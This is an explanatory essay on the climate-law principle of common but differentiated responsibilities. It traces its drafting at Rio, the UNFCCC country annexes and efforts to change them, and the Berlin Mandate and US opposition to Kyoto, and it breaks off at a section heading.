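# Common but differentiated responsibilities: the divide between developed and developing countries in climate agreements, and its counterpart in AI

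## What does "common but differentiated responsibilities" mean?

Common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) is the principle in international environmental law that all states share responsibility for a common problem, such as climate change, but have different duties in dealing with it. Diplomats wrote the principle into two texts in 1992, and states have argued over its meaning ever since. Lawyers use the term "differentiation" for any rule that gives some states different duties, deadlines or support from others. In climate treaties, these rules determine who must cut emissions, how soon, and who pays. Artificial intelligence raises a similar question, because a few states host the companies that build the most capable models, but the effects reach everyone.

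The principle is most fully developed in the UN climate regime, a set of treaties under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC, also the abbreviation for its secretariat). More than 140 states negotiated the convention in under seventeen months, according to the United Nations. They adopted the text in New York on 9 May 1992 and opened it for signature at the Rio Earth Summit that June, and it entered into force on 21 March 1994, according to IIED's *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC*. A framework convention sets an objective and some general duties and leaves the detail to later agreements, in this case chiefly the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets for developed countries only. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every party (a state that has joined) writes its own climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution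 (NDC), and renews it every five years. The parties meet each year at a Conference of the Parties (COP), where they decide by consensus. Much of the negotiation concerns mitigation (cutting greenhouse gas emissions, or enlarging the forests and other "sinks" that absorb them) and adaptation (coping with the warming that still occurs). Developing countries mostly negotiate as one bloc, the G77 and China.

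### From Stockholm to Rio

States made allowances for poorer countries in environmental texts well before anyone spoke of a principle. The declaration adopted at the 1972 UN conference in Stockholm had no real counterpart to CBDR, but its Principle 23 warned that standards suited to the most advanced countries might be inappropriate for developing ones and impose social costs on them. Cullet's *Differential Treatment in Environmental Law* points out that other parts of the declaration linked underdevelopment to a need for financial and technical aid, and called on rich countries to spread environmental technology on terms that poorer ones could bear. The declaration therefore already included lighter standards and material help, the two things developing countries would later seek under CBDR, but it did not mention who had caused the damage.

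In March 1992, China and Pakistan submitted a draft declaration for the coming Rio summit on behalf of the developing countries. The Group of 77's *Rio de Janeiro Charter/Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) stated that developed countries "shall provide" new and additional money, and technology on concessional terms, because they bore the "main historical and current responsibility" for damage to the world's environment and had the means to deal with it. Another principle in the draft would have made past environmental damage count in judging what was fair between people alive today.

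Little of that wording survived. Handl (2012), in *Declaration of the United Nations Conference on the Human Environment (Stockholm Declaration)*, describes weeks of procedural manoeuvring that ended only when Tommy Koh, the chairman of the preparatory committee, forced the matter with his own text. States adopted Koh's text at Rio without change. Under Principle 7 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, all states have a duty to cooperate, and they have common but differentiated responsibilities in view of their "different contributions to global environmental degradation". Developed countries also acknowledge their own responsibility in pursuing sustainable development, because of the pressure their societies put on the environment and the technology and money they command. The final text omitted the word "historical" and the duty to pay, but kept the idea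 that rich countries should lead partly because of the harm they do.

Negotiators of the climate convention took out the language that based responsibility on what a state had done. Under Article 3(1) of the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, parties should protect the climate on the basis of equity and in line with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and "accordingly" developed countries should take the lead. The article does not mention contributions, pressures or past emissions, and the added words "and respective capabilities" shift the emphasis from what a state did to what it can do.

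The omission was deliberate. Susan Biniaz, a State Department lawyer, negotiated the article for the United States and described the bargaining in a 2002 talk, which the United States (2024) later filed among the annexes to a submission to the International Court of Justice. The developed countries disagreed among themselves. Some were ready to say that they should act first because they had filled the atmosphere with greenhouse gases. Others asked how they could answer for something they had not known to be harmful, and said they would go first because they had the means. The drafters chose words that fitted both accounts. Rajamani (2026), in *Untangling the Gordian knot*, adds a legal reason for the difference between the texts: states went over the operative terms of a binding treaty far more warily than they did a declaration that bound nobody. (The convention text is also the older of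 the two by five weeks, though the US submission has the order reversed.)

The *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* mentions past emissions in its preamble, where they create no duty. The preamble notes that the largest share of "historical and current" emissions came from developed countries, that emissions per person in developing countries were still low, and that those countries' share would grow as they developed. Developing countries have relied on that sentence for three decades. Historical responsibility, the claim that a state's past emissions should increase its present obligations, appears by name only once in the decisions of the parties, in a preamble from the 2010 conference in Cancún. The Mexican hosts drafted that text themselves and presented it in the final hours as take it or leave it, and Rajamani doubts that the term would have survived line-by-line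 bargaining.

### Three grounds for unequal duties

The phrase does not say why countries' duties should differ, and this question was central to its drafting. One reason is contribution, since those who did more of the damage should do more to repair it. Another is capability, since those with more money and technology can do more, whoever caused the problem. A third is vulnerability, since those whom the damage will hit hardest should carry less of the burden and receive more of the help. Diplomats often treat the three as one. That does no harm for the very poorest countries, which emitted little, have little and stand to lose a great deal. Two invented countries show what happens when the three reasons conflict.

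| | Aldora | Brenn |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 40 million | 10 million |
| Emissions since 1850 | 20 billion tonnes | 2 billion tonnes |
| Emissions per person this year | 5 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| Income per person | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| People living on land likely to flood | 2% | 60% |

Suppose one country, Aldora, industrialised early on coal and then declined, while another, Brenn, grew rich within a generation on a low-lying coast. Aldora owes far more if responsibility depends on emissions since 1850, because it has emitted ten times as much as Brenn in total and two and a half times as much per person. If responsibility depends on capability, Brenn owes more, since its people earn five times as much and its whole economy is larger. But Brenn's coast also makes it more vulnerable, which gives it the stronger claim to leniency even though it is better able to pay. The ranking by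 contribution also depends on which emissions are counted, because Brenn now emits more per person each year than Aldora does.

Of the three, only capability is generally accepted. Rajamani finds that every state accepts it as a basis for differentiation, though some want other bases as well. Article 3(2) of the convention covers vulnerability, and parties must give "full consideration" to the needs of developing countries that are particularly exposed. It also covers parties that would bear an "abnormal burden under the Convention", and the drafters recognised in the preamble the special difficulties of economies that depend on producing and exporting fossil fuels. An island threatened by rising seas and an oil exporter can therefore both claim special circumstances, the island because of climate change and the exporter because of the measures taken to limit it.

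States disagree about how much each has contributed to climate change, and partly about how to measure it. Developed countries emitted 57 per cent of the carbon dioxide that fossil fuels and industry released between 1850 and 2019, and the least developed countries 0.4 per cent, according to the UN climate panel's figures in Rajamani. In its written comments to the court, the United States (2024) included methane and forest clearance and measured warming instead of tonnes of carbon dioxide. By that measure, countries outside Annex I (the convention's list of industrialised countries) caused a little over 54 per cent of the warming since 1850 and nearly 70 per cent of the warming since 1992. Both sets of figures can be right because they measure different things, but neither is adjusted for population. More than four-fifths of the world's people live outside Annex I, so even by the American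 measure, Annex I countries have caused about four times as much warming since 1850 per current resident as other countries have.

Differentiation can also encourage more countries to sign, a purpose that Biniaz lists and that has little to do with fairness. A distinction between parties might be illogical on the merits but still worth making if it brings them in. Cullet likewise describes differential treatment as a mix of equity and rich countries' need to draw others into treaties on problems that worried the rich countries first.

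### The moral case and its critics

*Global Warming in an Unequal World* (Agarwal and Narain, 1991), published by the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi, is the best-known statement of the developing countries' grievance. It responded to a 1990 ranking of national greenhouse gas emissions by the World Resources Institute, a Washington research group, in which Brazil, China and India stood high. Agarwal and Narain called the ranking an example of "environmental colonialism". Part of their case was that the institute had used unrepresentative data. For Brazil, it had taken the forest loss of 1987, some 8 million hectares, as the average for the whole decade, although 1987 was the last year of a tax break for clearing land. A ten-year satellite survey gave 1.7 million hectares a year. Replacing the 1987 figure with a long-run average reduced Brazil's share of the world's net carbon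 dioxide emissions from nearly 15 per cent to 5.6 per cent. Agarwal and Narain's preferred figure for India's forests was also questionable, and they conceded that most Indian environmentalists would think it too low.

Oceans, soils and forests are natural sinks that absorb a good part of what humanity emits. Agarwal and Narain treated this capacity as a commons belonging equally to everyone, divided it among countries by population, and counted against each country only what it emitted beyond its share. India and China came out below their shares, so Agarwal and Narain wrote that neither country was responsible for "a single kg" of the carbon dioxide or methane building up in the air. This result depends on the premise of equal entitlement, and a reader who rejects the premise has no reason to accept the result. They also distinguished the "survival emissions" of the poor from the "luxury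 emissions" of the rich, as the India Environment Portal's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming* summarises it. On this view, methane from a subsistence farmer's paddy field should not count the same as exhaust from a second car. Agarwal and Narain proposed permits that countries could trade worldwide, so that those overusing the sinks would pay those underusing them.

The institute's president, Gus Speth, had already accepted that industrial countries were largely responsible and had the most resources to act, but he feared that pressing the argument too far would end in "a tragic stalemate". He calculated that if India and China alone came to emit as much per person as France did, total world emissions would rise by 68 per cent. Agarwal and Narain thought such talk amounted to blaming the victim. It is possible to accept both views, since Agarwal and Narain were addressing who had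 caused the problem and Speth was addressing whose future emissions would decide the outcome.

The philosopher Henry Shue made a more general form of the case in *Global Environment and International Inequality* (1999), using three principles of ordinary fairness. First, a party that has gained by imposing costs on others without their consent should take on extra burdens until it has offset that advantage. Second, the parties with the most should normally contribute the most to a shared effort. Third, when there is enough for everyone, nobody should have to fall below a decent minimum so that others can keep their surplus. Shue thought the case was strong because each principle led to the same conclusion, that the wealthy industrial states should bear the initial costs. This was a fair description of the rich and poor blocs of the 1990s, but it would not hold for Aldora and Brenn.

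Eric Posner and David Weisbach, law professors at the University of Chicago, attacked the argument in *Climate Change Justice* (2010). They wanted a climate treaty and agreed that rich countries should help poor ones, but they objected to using the treaty to provide that help. They argued that blame for past emissions fits badly with the ordinary idea of making a wrongdoer pay a victim. Many of the emitters are dead, most acted before anyone understood the danger, and a charge on "the United States" falls on living taxpayers who did not produce those emissions. They also thought a treaty was a poor way to move money to the poor, since emission rights go to governments and populous countries are not always needy. Finally, because no state has to sign, a major emitter will stay out of a treaty that it thinks would leave it worse off, and then nobody gains.

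Shue had anticipated the objections that past emitters did not know the harm they were causing and that many of them are now dead. He replied that people can be made to pay for harm they caused unknowingly without being punished for it, and that people born later in industrial countries still enjoy the wealth that the emissions built. The second reply is persuasive, but it bases responsibility on something closer to capability than contribution. Aldora's coal left it with little wealth, so on this reasoning it owes little, however much it burned. Governments also cannot plead ignorance about emissions since the late 1980s, when, by the United States' own account to the court, states became generally aware of the risk. But counting only emissions since then would help developed countries as well, because developing countries' share of the warming is much larger after 1992 than before.

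The objection about transferring money predates Posner and Weisbach. Cullet quotes the American lawyer Christopher Stone, who asked in 2004 why anyone should help the poor by giving them a "right to pollute" when more aid would do it directly. Cullet answers that an international legal order needs legitimacy in the eyes of most of the world's people, and cannot earn it merely by declaring unequal states equal. That explains why law should respond to inequality somewhere, but not quite why it should do so in a climate treaty. A more direct answer is that a treaty has to divide the cost of cutting emissions, and choosing to ignore wealth when dividing it has consequences for the poor that later aid may not put right. Posner and Weisbach's separation of aid from climate policy works if the aid arrives. Their point about consent is harder to answer, because a treaty needs the signatures of both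 large emitters that refuse to pay for past emissions and large developing countries that refuse to overlook them.

### Does the principle bind anyone?

If CBDR were a rule of general international law, a poor state could invoke it against a rich one under any treaty, or under none. The United States has worked since 1992 to prevent that. During the negotiation of Article 3, it proposed amendments that, according to Rajamani, had three aims. The first was to deny the article the status of binding principle, and the convention accordingly includes a note that the titles of articles, including "Principles", serve only to assist the reader. The second was to soften the language, so that the listed ideas "guide" the parties rather than command them. The third was to limit the article to "the Parties" and their actions under this convention, so that nobody could later cite it as evidence of a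 custom binding all states. The drafters also added "inter alia", which lets parties take other considerations into account.

At Rio the Americans took the same position on Principle 7. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that only they wanted to reopen the declaration, and when no other country supported them, they submitted their reservations in writing. The United States would not accept any reading of Principle 7 that implied it had an international obligation or liability, or that implied "any diminution in the responsibilities of developing countries". Its delegates repeated the statement at the Johannesburg summit in 2002.

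The legal argument that CBDR is not customary international law has some force. A rule becomes customary law when states follow it widely and almost uniformly because they believe the law requires it. The United States told the court that states have never agreed on one wording of CBDR, let alone one meaning, and that its appearance in different forms across treaties proves only that states agreed to it in those treaties. Germany, usually far more accommodating on climate, also denied that the principle had any force in climate law independent of the Paris Agreement. But the African Union called it the building block of international climate law, and Brazil called it the "linchpin" of the regime.

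Some lawyers go further than the American government. Thomas Leclerc, in a 2021 chapter that the United States attached to its comments, argues that CBDR never had any legal value and that the convention's 197 parties probably have 197 versions of what it requires. That seems too strong, because the principle appears in an operative article of a treaty in force, and lawyers routinely work with terms whose content is just as disputed, such as equity. In 2025 the court took a middle position, treating CBDR as a guide to interpreting other rules but not as a source of new obligations, and leaving its exact status open.

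Handl thinks that being a developing country does not in itself lower a state's environmental obligations, and cites a 2011 opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which looked to the capability actually available to the state concerned. On that view, a poor state may have to do less because it can do less, but its status as a developing country makes no further difference.

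Biniaz had a more practical complaint, drawn from ten years of negotiating. Before 1992, diplomats who wanted a longer deadline for poorer countries had to argue for it and say how long it should be. Afterwards they could invoke the principle, and when Biniaz asked what it implied for the text under negotiation, they often had no idea. In early 2002, in a negotiation over funding for the UN Environment Programme, developing countries argued that CBDR meant they need not pay. The European Union answered that the principle concerned global environmental problems, not the budgets of organisations. Charles Di Leva, a World Bank lawyer on the same panel as Biniaz, defended such principles, arguing that states need a common way of looking at a hard problem.

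Both may be right, since a shared outlook can lead delegates to negotiate without determining the text they write. Principle 7 does not define a developed country. Its sentence on differing contributions suggests a separate level of duty for every state, but the next sentence suggests just two groups. The negotiators of the climate convention avoided the problem of definition by listing countries by name.

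## How were countries divided in 1992, and why did the lists barely change?

The climate convention sorts its parties into three groups, and Article 4 gives each different duties. Every party must publish an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions, describe what it is doing about them, and cooperate on technology, research, education, adaptation and protecting carbon sinks. The industrialised countries in Annex I must also limit their emissions, with the aim of returning them to 1990 levels by 2000. According to UNFCCC's *Parties & Observers*, the countries in Annex II, a shorter list within Annex I, must also help fund emission cuts and adaptation in developing countries, and take "all practicable steps" to pass clean technology to developing countries and the former communist economies. The remaining parties, called non-Annex I countries, have only the general duties.

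The convention also treats some countries within each group differently. The former communist countries in Annex I get "a certain degree of flexibility", including the choice of a base year other than 1990. Their industries shrank after 1990, so an earlier base year gave them a higher starting point. Annex I countries had six months to file their first report and most others had three years, while the least developed countries (a category the United Nations defines and reviews) could file whenever they chose.

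### Who went on which list

The convention gives no criterion for either list, but the names on them follow a clear pattern. The original Annex II consisted of the 24 members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, plus the European Economic Community. Annex I added eleven countries that were leaving communism, among them Poland, Ukraine and Russia. Beyond that, states largely chose their own group. Ukraine and Belarus counted as industrialised countries in transition, while Kazakhstan, another former Soviet republic, stayed off Annex I. *Different Perspectives on Differentiated Responsibilities* (Pauw, Bauer and colleagues, 2014) finds that the division essentially reflected income per person just after the Soviet collapse.

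The 1992 division roughly separated rich countries from poor ones, and average incomes were still far apart fifteen years later. *Constructed Peer Groups and Path Dependence in International Organizations* (Castro, Hörnlein and Michaelowa, 2012) puts average income per person in 2007, adjusted for prices, at about $33,600 in Annex I and $7,800 outside it. But the ranges overlapped widely. Incomes ran from $6,830 in Ukraine to $107,549 in Liechtenstein within Annex I, and from $280 in Liberia to $78,851 in Qatar outside it. Some oil exporters outside Annex I had the highest emissions per person in the world.

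Some placements were hard to defend even in 1992. Turkey had belonged to the OECD since 1961, so it went on both lists and acquired a duty to help finance developing countries, including Saudi Arabia, whose income per person was about twice Turkey's. *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* (2023), an article in the journal *Environmental Politics*, gives other examples. Israel was richer than several Annex I countries but stayed outside, as did Singapore, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates. Joyeeta Gupta, a scholar of climate policy whom Castro and colleagues quote, called the division "amateurish" because it had no clear criteria.

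### Seven countries under three measures

A stated criterion would have produced a different list, with the countries on it depending on the criterion chosen. The table ranks seven countries by three measures that negotiators often propose. The figures are rounded estimates for around 2023. Emissions include only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry, and income is GDP at market exchange rates.

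| Country | Present group | Emissions since 1850, billion tonnes | Emissions per person, tonnes a year | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Non-Annex I | 270 (1st) | 8 (3rd) | $13,000 (joint 4th) |
| India | Non-Annex I | 60 (2nd) | 2 (7th) | $2,500 (7th) |
| Ukraine | Annex I | 30 (3rd) | 4 (joint 5th) | $5,000 (6th) |
| South Korea | Non-Annex I | 20 (4th) | 11 (2nd) | $35,000 (1st) |
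| Saudi Arabia | Non-Annex I | 18 (5th) | 20 (1st) | $32,000 (2nd) |
| Turkey | Annex I | 12 (6th) | 5 (4th) | $13,000 (joint 4th) |
| Portugal | Annex I and II | 3 (7th) | 4 (joint 5th) | $27,000 (3rd) |

Three of the seven countries (Turkey, Portugal and Ukraine) are in Annex I. If those three places went instead to the countries with the highest cumulative emissions, China and India would replace Turkey and Portugal, and Ukraine would stay. If they went to the countries with the highest current emissions per person, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and China would replace all three members. If they went to the countries with the highest incomes, South Korea and Saudi Arabia would replace Ukraine and Turkey, and Portugal would stay. China would therefore change group under two of the measures and India under one. Turkey would lose its place under all three, which partly explains why it spent so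 long trying to leave.

India's second place also depends on its large population. Its emissions since 1850 come to about 45 tonnes per person alive today, the lowest of the seven countries, compared with roughly 800 for Ukraine. A government can usually find a defensible measure that puts its own country in the group with lighter obligations, so countries choosing a criterion would in effect have been negotiating over who pays.

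The convention's two-part list also places China in the same group as the poorest African states, despite large differences in emissions within that group. In the UN climate panel's figures for 1850 to 2019, the least developed countries account for almost none of the carbon dioxide, while the other developing countries account for roughly two-fifths, with China's share by far the largest. The list also matched emissions less well over time. According to figures cited by Pauw and colleagues, emissions from non-Annex I countries more than doubled between 1990 and 2008, while those from Annex I countries stayed roughly level.

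### The rules for changing a list

The drafters expected the lists to change. Article 4 required the parties to review them by 31 December 1998 and to consider amendments, but only "with the approval of the Party concerned". A majority therefore could not move a country into Annex I against its will.

A country that wanted to change its place on the lists still needed the other parties' agreement. The parties must first try to agree on an amendment by consensus, and may adopt it by a three-fourths vote only if every effort fails. One objector could therefore delay a change for years, and more than a quarter of the parties could block it. The last stage is easier. UNFCCC's *Review of information and possible decisions under Article 4.2(f) of the Convention* (1998) explains that an adopted change to an annex takes effect after six months for every party that has not objected in writing.

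Article 4 also allows a country outside Annex I to notify the United Nations that it intends to be bound by the Annex I emission duties. The country needs nobody else's consent, but it is not added to Annex I. The Kyoto Protocol had a separate list of numerical targets, Annex B, with its own amendment rules. In *The road less travelled*, Depledge (2009) found that voluntary movement between the annexes had a mixed record because of "onerous procedures" and "contentious politics". She wanted the rules for Annex B relaxed to let new countries join, even at some environmental risk.

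The review took place at the 1998 conference in Buenos Aires and achieved almost nothing. The secretariat reported beforehand that no further country had asked to join either annex. The resulting decision deals only with Turkey's wish to leave and postpones the question for a year (UNFCCC, 1998). The conference also had to judge whether the Annex I duties were strong enough. The G77 and China, Australia, the European Union and the United States each put forward their own draft, and they reached no conclusion (UNFCCC, 1998). Article 4 set no date for another review of the lists.

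### The countries that tried to move

Turkey objected to both placements and would not ratify the convention while they remained. In 1997 Pakistan and Azerbaijan proposed removing Turkey from both lists, arguing that it was "a medium developed country" whose emissions were a fraction of the Annex I average. Iran and Kuwait agreed. The European Union and Australia objected because the Kyoto Protocol was about to give Annex I countries binding targets, and Turkey would escape one if it were removed. They wanted Turkey to show first that it would accept obligations under the protocol.

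The dispute soon spread when the European Union argued that all OECD members, including recent entrants Mexico and South Korea, should take on commitments. Mexico rejected any link between OECD membership and duties under the convention, and South Korea insisted that its legal position differed from Turkey's. Both were legally correct, because the drafters had used OECD membership to compile the lists in 1992 but had not made it a condition. Joining the OECD later therefore did not change which list a country was on, and Mexico and South Korea remain non-Annex I countries. According to *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime*, however, South Korea accepted an implicit obligation to raise its climate ambition when it joined the OECD in 1996, which amounts to a partial graduation.

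In 2001 the parties reached a compromise on Turkey. They removed it from Annex II, kept it in Annex I, and invited one another to recognise its "special circumstances". The change took effect in June 2002, and Turkey ratified the convention in 2004 and joined the Kyoto Protocol in 2009. Although it was in Annex I, it never received a Kyoto target, because it had not been a party to the convention when the others negotiated theirs. It also had no duty to pay, and it received international funding to prepare its first report. Turkey was still asking to leave Annex I after the Paris Agreement.

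In 1998 Kazakhstan and Argentina both offered to accept emission targets. Castro and colleagues describe fierce opposition from other developing countries, which feared a precedent that would end in commitments for all of them. Argentina also faced a legal obstacle, as Castro and Kammerer (2021) point out in *The institutionalization of a cleavage*, because the treaties had no provision for a voluntary target by a country outside Annex I. Argentina would have had to join Annex I, which could have affected the development aid it received, and it stayed out.

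Kazakhstan used the notification route instead. It had ratified the Kyoto Protocol by October 2009, when the campaign group Climate Action Network welcomed the ratification in a newsletter, *Comparability of Effort and Chances of Survival* (2009). From then on, Kazakhstan counted as an Annex I country under the protocol and a non-Annex I country under the convention.

The successful moves into Annex I were all small or uncontroversial. In 1998 the Czech Republic and Slovakia replaced the former Czechoslovakia, and Croatia, Slovenia, Liechtenstein and Monaco joined. UNFCCC's *Amendments to the list in Annex I to the Convention* notes that all six had given their approval. Malta followed in October 2010 and Cyprus in January 2013, though neither entered Annex II. (Malta's move contradicts Castro and colleagues, who wrote in January 2012 that no country had ever moved into Annex I from the other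 group.) Malta and Cyprus have fewer than two million people between them, and both had joined the European Union in 2004, so they already shared in its climate policy and gave up little by changing lists.

No large emerging economy or Gulf oil exporter has ever joined Annex I. Joining would have brought costs, ended the country's claim to support, and angered its negotiating partners, with very little in return. The convention also lacked an income or emissions threshold, like those in some other treaties, that could have moved a country into Annex I automatically as it grew richer.

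### Exceptions in place of amendments

Since the parties could rarely change the lists, they made exceptions. *Multi-layered differentiation in the climate regime* argues that these amounted to a finer system of differentiation long before the Paris Agreement. Part of that system was in the convention from the start, in Article 4(8), which names nine kinds of developing country with special needs, including small islands, landlocked states, places prone to drought, and economies that depend on fossil fuels. The convention defines none of the nine, so in practice a country declares that it belongs and the others accept this or object.

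Turkey's "special circumstances" were a different kind of exception because they applied to one named country. Turkey cited the phrase for years, and at the Paris conference in 2015 it asked the organisers to treat it as a separate negotiating group.

Iceland won an exception by arguing that its economy was so small that one new industrial plant could noticeably raise national emissions. In 1998 it proposed that very small emitters should not have to count emissions from a project that added more than 5 per cent to their total, provided the plant used the best environmental practice. The European Union and Canada worried about reopening the Kyoto targets and about factories moving to Iceland, and small island states objected to granting exemptions before the protocol was in force. After three years the parties agreed, but capped the exemption at 1.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.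 Only Iceland and Monaco said they would use the rule.

The Kyoto targets also varied. Relative to 1990 levels, the European Community had to cut its emissions by 8 per cent and Japan by 6 per cent, while Russia only had to keep its emissions level and Iceland could increase its emissions by 10 per cent. The article suggests that these differences weakened the case for treating developing countries as a single group. If Norway and Canada could have different targets, it was difficult to explain why Singapore and Botswana should both have none.

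These cases show that the two blocs were less rigid than commonly pictured, but not that the main division had softened. Turkey's and Iceland's exceptions reduced the duties of countries already in Annex I. Apart from South Korea's informal promise, none of these cases added to what fast-growing emitters outside Annex I had to do, which was the change the lists most needed to keep up with emissions.

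### Did the lists themselves drive countries apart?

Rich and poor countries would have disagreed about climate policy even without the annexes, so Castro and colleagues tested whether the lists made matters worse by comparing similar countries in different groups. They went through the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a daily report on the talks, for about 90 days of meetings from December 2007 to December 2009, and recorded each time one country supported another's statement. On 5 June 2008, for example, Japan backed a European Union proposal for a carbon capture and storage pilot phase, which counted as one instance of Japanese support for the Union.

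They measured how often each of 173 countries and coalitions supported nine prominent speakers. Three of the speakers were in Annex I (the European Union, the United States and Russia). The other six were China, India, Saudi Arabia, Tuvalu, the African Group and the Alliance of Small Island States. Open support was rare. On average, a country endorsed between 0.4 and 1 per cent of a speaker's interventions.

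Castro and colleagues then estimated the effect of Annex I membership, controlling for characteristics such as income, emissions, population, political freedom and vulnerability to climate change. As expected, Annex I countries supported the three Annex I speakers more, and the other six less, than otherwise similar countries did. The effect was statistically significant for all nine speakers except the United States and Saudi Arabia. The difference was largest for Russia, which Annex I countries supported in about 4 per cent more of its statements.

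A stricter test compared each country only with the five most similar countries in the other group. It gave larger but less certain estimates, which were significant for Russia, India, Tuvalu, the African Group and Saudi Arabia. Most countries were excluded because they had no close counterpart across the divide. About 39 remained, only seven or eight of them in Annex I. With so few cases, one or two talkative delegations can easily change the results. The Bulletin also attributes statements to countries only for open meetings, while most of the real bargaining happens in closed ones. The journal version, *Constructed peer groups and path dependence in international organizations* (2014), likewise concluded that the split had "amplified the divide".

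Castro and Kammerer repeated the analysis with far more data, coding 62,097 instances of support or opposition between pairs of countries and coalitions from 1995 to 2013. For example, when the European Union (EU) suggested in 1999 that all countries should eventually limit their emissions, and China and India replied that Annex I countries had the main responsibility, the coders recorded two conflicts with the EU and an agreement between China and India. After controlling for the countries' characteristics and past dealings, the predicted chance that an exchange would be cooperative was 7 to 27 per cent higher if both countries were in the same group, depending on the group and the subject.

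The larger dataset also made it possible to test two explanations for this. If the exemption gave non-Annex I countries something to defend together, the effect should have been strongest when the talks turned to emission cuts. It was strongest then for those countries, even though they differed from one another far more than Annex I countries did. Pairs from opposite groups also clashed more on that subject. Oil exporters and islands threatened by rising seas want very different things from climate policy, but both had reason to resist a precedent that might take away their status. The other explanation was that delegates who met constantly as a group came to think alike, but then the effect should have strengthened over the years, and it did not.

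The evidence cannot fully separate the effect of the lists from that of older loyalties. Non-Annex I countries are nearly the same set as the G77 and China, and the G77 dates from 1964. When Castro and Kammerer accounted for shared membership of that bloc, the effect of the lists weakened but did not disappear. Nobody can observe how the same negotiations would have gone without the lists. The lists probably hardened an existing division by giving one side a valuable exemption.

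If incentives are the main cause, the remedy Castro and colleagues propose is to tie privileges to a country's circumstances instead of its name, or to agree in advance on the point at which it loses them. If countries had adopted such a rule in 1992, most developing countries would have lost nothing for many years. By the time China and South Korea had grown rich enough for a threshold to matter, introducing one would have meant demanding that particular governments give up their privileges, and they could refuse.

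## Did exempting developing countries widen participation or narrow it?

A country can join a climate treaty without accepting any limit on its emissions. The climate convention has 198 parties, and the European Commission counts 192 that ratified the Kyoto Protocol. But the protocol set targets for only 38 countries (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016, *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*), and one of those, the United States, never ratified it. Ratifying required almost nothing of the other 150 or so parties and gave them a chance to sell emission credits. The exemption could therefore have increased the treaty's membership while reducing the number of countries it bound.

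### From Berlin to the Senate

The parties agreed on the exemption at their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, when they opened the talks that led to the Kyoto Protocol. Their decision, the Berlin Mandate, called for numerical limits on Annex I emissions by dates such as 2005, 2010 and 2020. It also ruled out "any new commitments for non-Annex I Parties" in those talks, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1* lists three reasons developing countries had refused binding commitments: the industrialised countries had caused the problem, poor countries had to put development first, and they were less able to pay. The mandate covered one round of talks and did not promise a permanent exemption, but it set no end date.

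The Clinton administration accepted the mandate, but the US Senate did not, and the Constitution requires two-thirds of voting senators to approve a treaty. On 25 July 1997, four months before the Kyoto conference, senators adopted a resolution drafted by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records 95 votes in favour, none against and five senators not voting. The Byrd-Hagel resolution had no legal force, but American negotiators learned from it which treaties the Senate would reject.

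The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) gives two separate grounds for refusing to sign a climate treaty. The first is that the treaty sets new limits for Annex I countries without also setting "new specific scheduled commitments to limit or reduce" developing countries' emissions in the same period. The second is that it would seriously harm the American economy. The word "or" joins them, so the Senate could still have objected on economic grounds to a treaty that bound China and India.

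The first condition required developing countries to limit their emissions, though not to make equal cuts. A limit that let China's emissions grow by half might have satisfied the wording, but the Berlin Mandate excluded even that. The State Department had proposed to take up developing countries' limits after Kyoto, but the senators ruled this out by insisting that the limits apply in the same period as developed countries'.

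In October 1997 President Clinton pledged that the United States would not accept binding obligations "unless key developing nations meaningfully participate", words the Illinois General Assembly later quoted in a resolution. The Kyoto conference did not secure that participation. The administration signed the protocol anyway but told Congress that it would not seek ratification until developing countries made commitments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty*.

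Hovi, Sprinz and Bang (2010), in *Why the United States did not become a party*, asked 26 German, Norwegian and American participants and observers about three explanations for why American negotiators agreed to a treaty that the Senate had rejected in advance. The interviewees gave least support to the idea that Europeans preferred an ambitious treaty without the Americans to a weaker one with them. They found it more plausible that delegations had thought the Senate was bluffing. Hovi and colleagues found strong support for the third explanation, that the Clinton administration had given up on ratification and wanted an agreement that made it look climate-friendly. If so, nobody at Kyoto was seriously testing what the Senate would accept, and the Senate's unanimous vote is weak evidence of how senators would have treated a different text.

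### The rejection of 2001

In his *Letter to Members of the Senate on the Kyoto Protocol* (2001), President George W. Bush opposed the protocol because it exempted "80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy. The Senate had given the same two reasons. The 80 per cent was a share of population. In India, Down To Earth's *Look who's talking!* (2001) replied that the "population centers" Bush had named emitted extremely little per person.

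In the rest of the letter, Bush refused to limit carbon dioxide from American power plants under domestic law, a decision unrelated to China's obligations. He cited a government forecast of higher electricity prices, shortages in California, the country's dependence on coal for more than half its electricity, and "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge". Three months later, in his *Remarks on Global Climate Change* (2001), Bush complained again that China and India were exempt. He added that the targets were arbitrary, that meeting them would lead to job losses, and that the protocol did not cover soot or ozone.

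The economic objection was serious. The protocol required the United States to cut its emissions to 7 per cent below the 1990 level, and by 2000 they were roughly 15 per cent above it. The country would have had to cut them by about a fifth within a decade or buy allowances abroad. American industry had also opposed targets before the exemption existed. Around the time of the Berlin conference, the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for large companies, was already pressing the government to oppose any set targets, according to the encyclopedia entry *Berlin Mandate*. On the day of the Senate vote, the Republican politician Jack Kemp described the resolution as a stand against treaties that would cause serious economic harm, in an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1997).

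The exemption was still a real reason for American opposition. It united senators who disagreed about almost everything else in climate policy, and it strengthened the economic complaint, because American firms would have faced costs that their Chinese competitors would not. But Bush's other reasons would have remained even if developing countries had accepted limits.

### How much of the world's emissions the targets covered

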